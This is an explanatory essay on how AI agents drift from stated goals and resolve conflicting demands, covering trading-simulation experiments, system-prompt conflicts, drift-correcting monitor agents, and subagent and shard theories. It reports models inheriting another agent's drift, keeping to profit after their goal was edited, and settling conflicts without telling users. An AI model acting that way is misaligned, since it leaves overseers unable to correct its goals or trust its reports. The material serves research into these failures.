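The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters and continue for another ten, with access to the record of GPT-4o mini's drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the record included a preparatory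 phase of 32 quarters.

After the long preparatory phase, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because they had told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. When they left this instruction out of the prompt in the takeover test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. So some apparent drift may come from models interpreting the goal differently.

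Another experiment came close to a goal-swap test. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. They also reversed the pressure at that point, so the emails now argued for profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The models that didn't switch may have followed the emails, their own past actions or both.

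A model's general tendency to obey the system prompt didn't predict whether it would resist drift. In a separate test, the user directly asked for the opposite of the goal in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it next most often, but it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually did what the user asked, although they had reliably switched goals when the prompt changed.

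Inherited drift was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models returned to this rule after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The scores here may partly measure values from training rather than drift, because those values could lead an agent to put the sickest patients first.

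The pressure test used the record of a single drifting run by GPT-4o mini, so the results may depend on that record. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. These experiments show that a model can resist direct pressure and still adopt another agent's drift, but they are poor evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 do so.

### Why a prompt is a weak goal module

A system prompt resembles a goal module in that anyone with access can read it and change it without retraining the model. But the agent has no separate component that scores each action against the prompt. The network takes the goal as input along with the emails and the record of past trades, all of which influence the next action, and editing the prompt doesn't remove the emails or the record.

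An agent's record of past purchases can outweigh its prompt. Suppose the prompt makes the right purchase 50 times as likely as the wrong one, and each wrong purchase in the record multiplies the odds of another by 1.2. After 22 wrong purchases, those odds have grown by a factor of 1.2²², or about 55, which is enough to outweigh the prompt. If a stronger prompt makes the right purchase 1,000 times as likely, it takes 38 wrong purchases to outweigh it. A record of right purchases makes further right purchases more likely, which may be why newer models held steady from a clean start but not after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

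It is also hard to tell why a prompted agent went wrong, because no one can look up which action ranked highest under its goal. Asking the agent helps only sometimes. In the 2025 simulations, the goals that models stated at the end largely matched their drift scores, but in the 2026 experiments, several models identified the right goal and still didn't fully act on it.

Developers can keep an agent's goal more separate from the conversation history. *When Users Change Their Minds* (September 2026) tests whether agents follow a user's current wishes after the user has replaced or withdrawn earlier ones. Agents still made many errors when they only used various methods of managing the conversation history. Agents did better with an added component that keeps an explicit, up-to-date record of what the user wants, and a small model was enough to maintain it. Such a record is easier to inspect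 than a long conversation, but the agent can still act on an old habit unless something also checks its actions against the record.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) adds a second agent that watches the first and corrects it during the task. Drift is hard to catch because each step can look reasonable on its own, and a check at the end may come after most of the work is done. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train the second agent to detect and correct drift.

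## The argument from animals and robots to AI agents

A robot arm that reaches for an object's old position looks a lot like an overtrained rat pressing its lever. But predicting how AI agents will fail from how animals and robots fail takes more than a likeness between two failures. The argument needs four premises:

1. A hybrid agent has parts that can favour different actions.
2. When they do, something other than the goal module's ranking settles what the agent does.
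3. That arbiter works like one of the mechanisms known from animals or robots.
4. An agent with such an arbiter will fail in the ways characteristic of that mechanism.

### Are there parts at all?

The first premise is true of hybrid agents by definition, so how widely it applies depends on how many agents are hybrid. A single network trained end to end may have no parts that anyone could remove or change separately. "Goal" and "habit" would then be names an observer gives to two tendencies of one computation.

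One reply is that the parts only have to be separable in their effects. In π0.5, for example, researchers could mask one route from the instruction to the movement and leave the other working. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for something similar in language models by putting one instruction in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as to answer in plain prose and to answer in JSON, a data format. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of these conflicts. A simple classifier that read the network's activity just before the reply predicted with 97 per cent accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the instructions in conflict and their wording. On four of the conflicts, pushing the activity in a suitable direction raised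 the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent.

However, a signal that researchers can read does not necessarily determine the model's behaviour. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to only 16 per cent. In two other models, classifiers trained on one category of conflict were right about 50 and 56 per cent of the time on other categories, where chance is 50 per cent. These networks seem to contain separable influences, but no single component that holds the goal in every conflict. Researchers can therefore study how the influences compete, but cannot conclude that a correct goal module was overridden.

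### Authority by construction

Designers can try to make the second premise false by letting the goal module override the others. Developers of language models attempt this when they train a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's message. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, all eight models obeyed an unopposed instruction at least 94 per cent of the time. When instructions conflicted, obedience to the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 per cent.

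The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to see how much authority the system prompt added. The system prompt added some authority in three models and made almost no difference in two. The remaining three followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in an ordinary message. If training hasn't established a clear priority, other features of the instructions may determine which one a model follows. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) suggests that these features include how recent an instruction is, how important it seems and how directly the user asks.

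The argument does not apply where a designer has built in authority, but that authority may cover only some of an agent's conflicts. A veto applies only to what the policy proposes, and a search procedure applies only to the moves it examines. The second premise can therefore be true of one conflict and false of another in the same agent.

### Does the arbiter resemble a known one?

End-to-end training adjusts the arbiter along with everything else, much as evolution adjusted the brains of animals. Of the faults found in robots whose weights people set by hand, training should remove those that are common in the training data and heavily penalised, but do much less about the rest. Evolution similarly left pigeons pecking at a light even when pecking meant they got no food, presumably because that arrangement was rare in nature.

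This reply gives a reason to expect failures in unusual situations, but not failures of any particular kind. To identify the mechanism, an experimenter could strengthen one demand in small steps while holding the other constant. A winner-take-all arbiter should switch abruptly, and if it has persistence, it should switch back at a different point when the demand weakens. An arbiter that adds votes may produce compromise actions in between. If priority is fixed, strengthening the lower-ranked demand should make no difference.

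The evidence from existing studies is less direct. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized language models two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for resolving conflicts. The models took one side in 45 per cent of responses, blended the two in 30 per cent, answered separately for each role in 23 per cent and refused in 2 per cent.

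The way the prompt presented the roles changed this mix. Asking for an answer "as" one role and then "as" the other produced more separate answers, while describing the traits of both without naming the roles produced more one-sided answers. On average, about 28 per cent of responses would have to change category to turn the mix under one presentation into the mix under another, compared with 3 per cent for small changes of wording within one presentation. A network whose way of settling conflicts changes this much with the prompt probably has no single arbiter resembling the basal ganglia or a voting system. The third premise is better supported when engineers have written the arbiter, as in a chess engine's search.

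Even then, the fourth premise requires detail. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulated agent on a plane with three places to reach and one to avoid. At each step, it considered ten random moves and took the one with the highest score from any single goal. Each place stopped attracting the agent for a while after the agent reached it, so the agent kept travelling between the three. When the agent instead took the move with the highest total score across all its goals, it settled in one spot. Giving the original agent a mildly attractive object that was always nearby made it zigzag and return to places it had just left. Someone who knew only that the agent had several competing goals could not have predicted which of these behaviours it would show.

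### Five predictions

The mechanisms still suggest what to look for. Each prediction below comes with an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| When two demands are nearly equal, the agent does something irrelevant to both | Irrelevant actions are no more common near the balance point than far from it | Untested |
| The agent dithers between two demands or stays with one too long | It switches when switching is worth the cost, however close the demands are | Undue persistence supported, dithering untested |
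| When the goal signal lapses, a default behaviour takes over | Without a goal, the agent stops, asks or acts at random | Supported in some robot policies |
| The agent takes compromise actions that nobody asked for | Every conflict ends in one side's first choice | Weakly supported in language models |
| Habit beats the stated goal in familiar settings | The agent follows a new goal as well in familiar settings as in unfamiliar ones | Supported in robot policies, contradicted in some language-model agents |

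### Irrelevant actions

The terns' preening belonged to neither of the drives in conflict, and it came mainly when those drives were evenly matched. An AI agent's odd output would be a displacement activity only if it, too, were a third behaviour with its own cause. For example, a coding agent given two contradictory instructions about a program might start tidying the comments in an unrelated file. This would be a candidate only if the agent tidied less when one instruction was clearly stronger.

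Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values from their training, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 60 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, Llama 3.3 70B to 42, and the other four models to five or fewer. The study labels these replies "derail", but a clarifying question is relevant to the request, so it is closer to the delivery robot calling the dispatcher than to a tern preening.

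Jalal-Kamali also found a direction in Llama's internal activity that controlled how often it asked questions. Pushing the activity one way along this direction raised the share of test requests that led to questions from 40 to 86 per cent, and pushing it the other way eliminated the questions. Like the experiment in which mice groomed after a flash of light, this doesn't show that a conflict normally triggers the behaviour. The requests that led to questions were also more ambiguous, and that alone could explain why Llama asked.

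The role conflicts in Lee and colleagues provide little evidence on whether conflict leads agents to take irrelevant actions, because the study had no category for such actions. They might have been counted as unresolved responses, but almost no responses were. A proper test could borrow the method from Zhang, Guo and Simpson's fly experiment, which used two beams of light. The experimenter would strengthen one of two conflicting instructions until the agent followed each about half the time, then count unrelated actions at that setting and at settings where the agent clearly favoured one instruction. The agent would need other actions available to it, and a chatbot answering a single question has few.

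*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, uses the similar term "goal displacement" differently, to mean replies in which reassurance replaces help. The test is whether a reply still does something substantial for the user's goal after the reassuring sentences are deleted. If someone asks how to contest a parking fine and gets only sympathy, the answer is poor, but that alone is not evidence of two evenly matched demands.

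### Dithering and persistence

Language-model agents often stay with a choice too long. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two peers, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the agents typically settled on a peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm for balancing exploration against reward mostly chose the better peer and still tried the other occasionally. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar problem in long tasks, where an agent adopts one reading of the evidence early and interprets the rest of the task through it.

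Persistence is harder to judge when the agent chooses its own goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe. On every turn the player chose which potion to try to brew. People gradually explored, while most models either kept brewing one potion they had worked out or performed poorly. The players did not know that a test on all the recipes would follow, so repeating a success wasn't clearly a mistake.

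Those experiments did not set two demands against each other. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a closer case, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. An agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needed. In a team, an agent assigned to verify answers may keep rejecting correct ones, so the other agents revise them repeatedly.

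Repetition can also arise without conflict. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless loops to software that sets no effective limit on the loop's turns, time or retries. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o try to open a simulated mechanical puzzle in which some parts blocked others. It had only one goal, yet it often repeated the same sequence of moves. When the researchers reported the wrong outcome for 40 per cent of its moves, its success rate rose from 23 to about 66 per cent, and it repeated itself less. The false reports may have helped by breaking up the repetition.

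A loop by itself is therefore weak evidence of competing demands. Suppose competing demands would produce a loop 80 per cent of the time and other causes 60 per cent of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing a loop would raise the probability of competing demands only from 50 to 57 per cent. More switching as two demands become closer in strength would be better evidence, because we wouldn't expect a missing time limit to cause that pattern.

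### Defaults, compromises and habits

The experiments that removed robots' instructions largely supported the third prediction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed most of its usual tasks, though π0 seldom did. The instructions were missing from the start, whereas a subsumption robot's default can take over partway through a task. Deleting the instruction mid-task would test the prediction more directly.

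Evidence for unwanted compromises comes mainly from language models, and much of it is ambiguous. The role-conflict prompts asked for both roles, so the user had arguably requested a blended answer. Of the blended answers, 35 per cent still leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62 per cent leaned towards the buyer. A vote with unequal weights would produce this lean, but so could a bias in the language model that scored the responses.

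The people affected may not know that a model has arbitrated between conflicting demands. When Lee and colleagues asked the models directly whether the two roles were compatible, 72 per cent of responses acknowledged a conflict, but only 22 per cent of ordinary answers stated it explicitly. *ConInstruct* (2025) likewise found that models good at detecting contradictory requirements often carried on without mentioning them.

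*Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a model whose system prompt demanded a reply entirely in English while the user demanded one entirely in French. The model wrote a long passage in French and then drifted into English. With the two languages reversed, and after an adjustment to its internal activity, it explained in English that it could only respond in French. These are individual examples. The mixed text looks more like a switch of control partway through than a compromise action in the strict sense, because it breaks both rules and would get no support in a vote between them.

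Goal-swap tests on robot policies strongly support the fifth prediction, but the evidence from language-model agents is less consistent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid that sometimes contained a key. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75 per cent were towards the key, perhaps because keys are usually worth having in games. But 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, so the key rarely delayed it much. Contrary to the prediction, the GPT and Gemini models in the trading experiments changed course as soon as researchers edited the goal. A habit seems to override a goal when it is strong enough relative to that goal, as the reward formula implies, and not merely because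 the setting is familiar.

### Committees that stay divided

All five predictions assume that the parts of an agent remain in conflict. Some theorists think capable agents will not stay divided, based on coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent wastes resources unless its choices maximise a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. For example, someone who pays a penny each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea ends up with the same drink and three pennies less.

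In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described agents that avoid this trap without having such a function. He imagined a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
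| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

If the committee has cheese, it accepts whichever topping someone offers first, then refuses to swap that topping for the other because one member would lose. Every swap it accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers none, so the total always rises and no series of offers can bring the committee back to a topping it gave up. But the topping it ends up with depends on the order of the offers.

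Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. He saw markets as an example, since their behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among traders, and he thought human minds might be similar.

If a unanimous committee arbitrates between an agent's parts, every part has a veto, which favours whatever the agent is already doing. Suppose the delivery robot's goal module and learned policy both have vetoes. At the second floor, the goal module can keep the robot in the lift. But if a person pushes the robot into the corridor, the policy can stop it from going back in.

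A committee can describe an agent's choices without existing inside the agent. If committees can represent so many patterns of preference, we have to examine an agent's internal workings to find out whether it really has competing parts.

Shard theory is a claim about those workings. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, credits it to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They propose that human values consist of "shards", which are influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and then to work out where one might be.

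Udell and Noosphere89 extend the idea to artificial networks. Circuits that lead to reward become more likely to activate in similar situations, and in a large network they might be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. On this view, an agent trained by reinforcement is divided from the beginning, and the situation determines which parts influence its behaviour. That fits the fifth prediction. But researchers would have to locate and count the shards in a network before they could test the theory properly. Finding the direction that controls Llama's clarifying questions is a step towards that, although a tendency to ask questions barely counts as a value.

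### Why the parts might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. They use themselves as the example, and three of their pizzas are enough to show the point:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

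John ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third. David ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half their evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If each man scores his first choice 3, his second 2 and his third 1, then with the vetoes David averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they sign a contract to accept both swaps, David averages 2.5 and John 2. The committee then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might.

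The same contract can be unfair if one offer is more common. Suppose pepperoni is offered on three evenings out of four. Without a contract, David averages 2.5 and John 1.25. If both give up their vetoes, David drops to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the contract is signed. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third, David can expect 2.75 and John 1.5.

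Wentworth's original committee could make no such gain. A utility function can give pepperoni and mushroom the same value, and a slight reluctance to swap then explains the committee's refusals. The argument for merging works only if there are two options the committee can rank and a third it can't compare with either.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps, including that members who expect different offers may not agree on a contract. They also note that the members in the example ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign. This would be odd for two people, but a system whose parts do not plan could still get such a contract from a designer, evolution or training.

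Other writers deny that missing preferences are the problem. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems intended to show that an agent with such gaps need not choose a plan that is worse by its own standards. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, reaches a similar conclusion from the case of someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. In the pizza case, an agent that has mushroom and knows that both offers are coming might accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with either of them in general. On this view, the committee loses because it judges each swap separately, and planning ahead would prevent the loss without a complete ranking.

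The two speakers in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* disagree about how strong the pressure to merge is. One argues that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no comparable reason for it to remove preferences that depend on history. The other replies that capable systems would avoid such preferences so as not to pass up gains.

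### Merging in a hybrid agent

The parties to a contract must be able to foresee a gain and keep an agreement. A learned policy that only maps situations to actions can do neither, so training would have to merge it with the goal module. Training merges the two only where their conflicts affect the reward, and in the delivery robot's records the address conflicted with the habit too rarely to affect the reward much.

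A goal module that plans ahead could gain control without any agreement between modules. A comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives the example of someone who feels terrible the morning after a party. Their wish to be productive gives them a reason to commit to not drinking again. Their wish for fun is about the present, so it does little to prevent that commitment in the morning. Long-term motives should therefore tend to gain control eventually, although the commenter concedes that advertising and friends keep reviving the short-term ones.

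The delivery robot's goal module could use the same asymmetry. If it can predict that the policy will move the robot out whenever the doors open at the second floor, it can choose a lift that doesn't stop there. The policy responds to open doors and doesn't influence the choice of lift. This works only if the goal module controls that choice and has an accurate model of the policy. The goal module could bypass the policy this way even if it had the wrong address.

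Merging would end dithering and standoffs but would not guarantee that the agent serves the stated goal. If training gave the habit most of the weight, the merged robot would roll out at the second floor without hesitation, whatever address it was given. A tester looking for signs of conflict would find none, but a goal-swap test would still reveal the failure.
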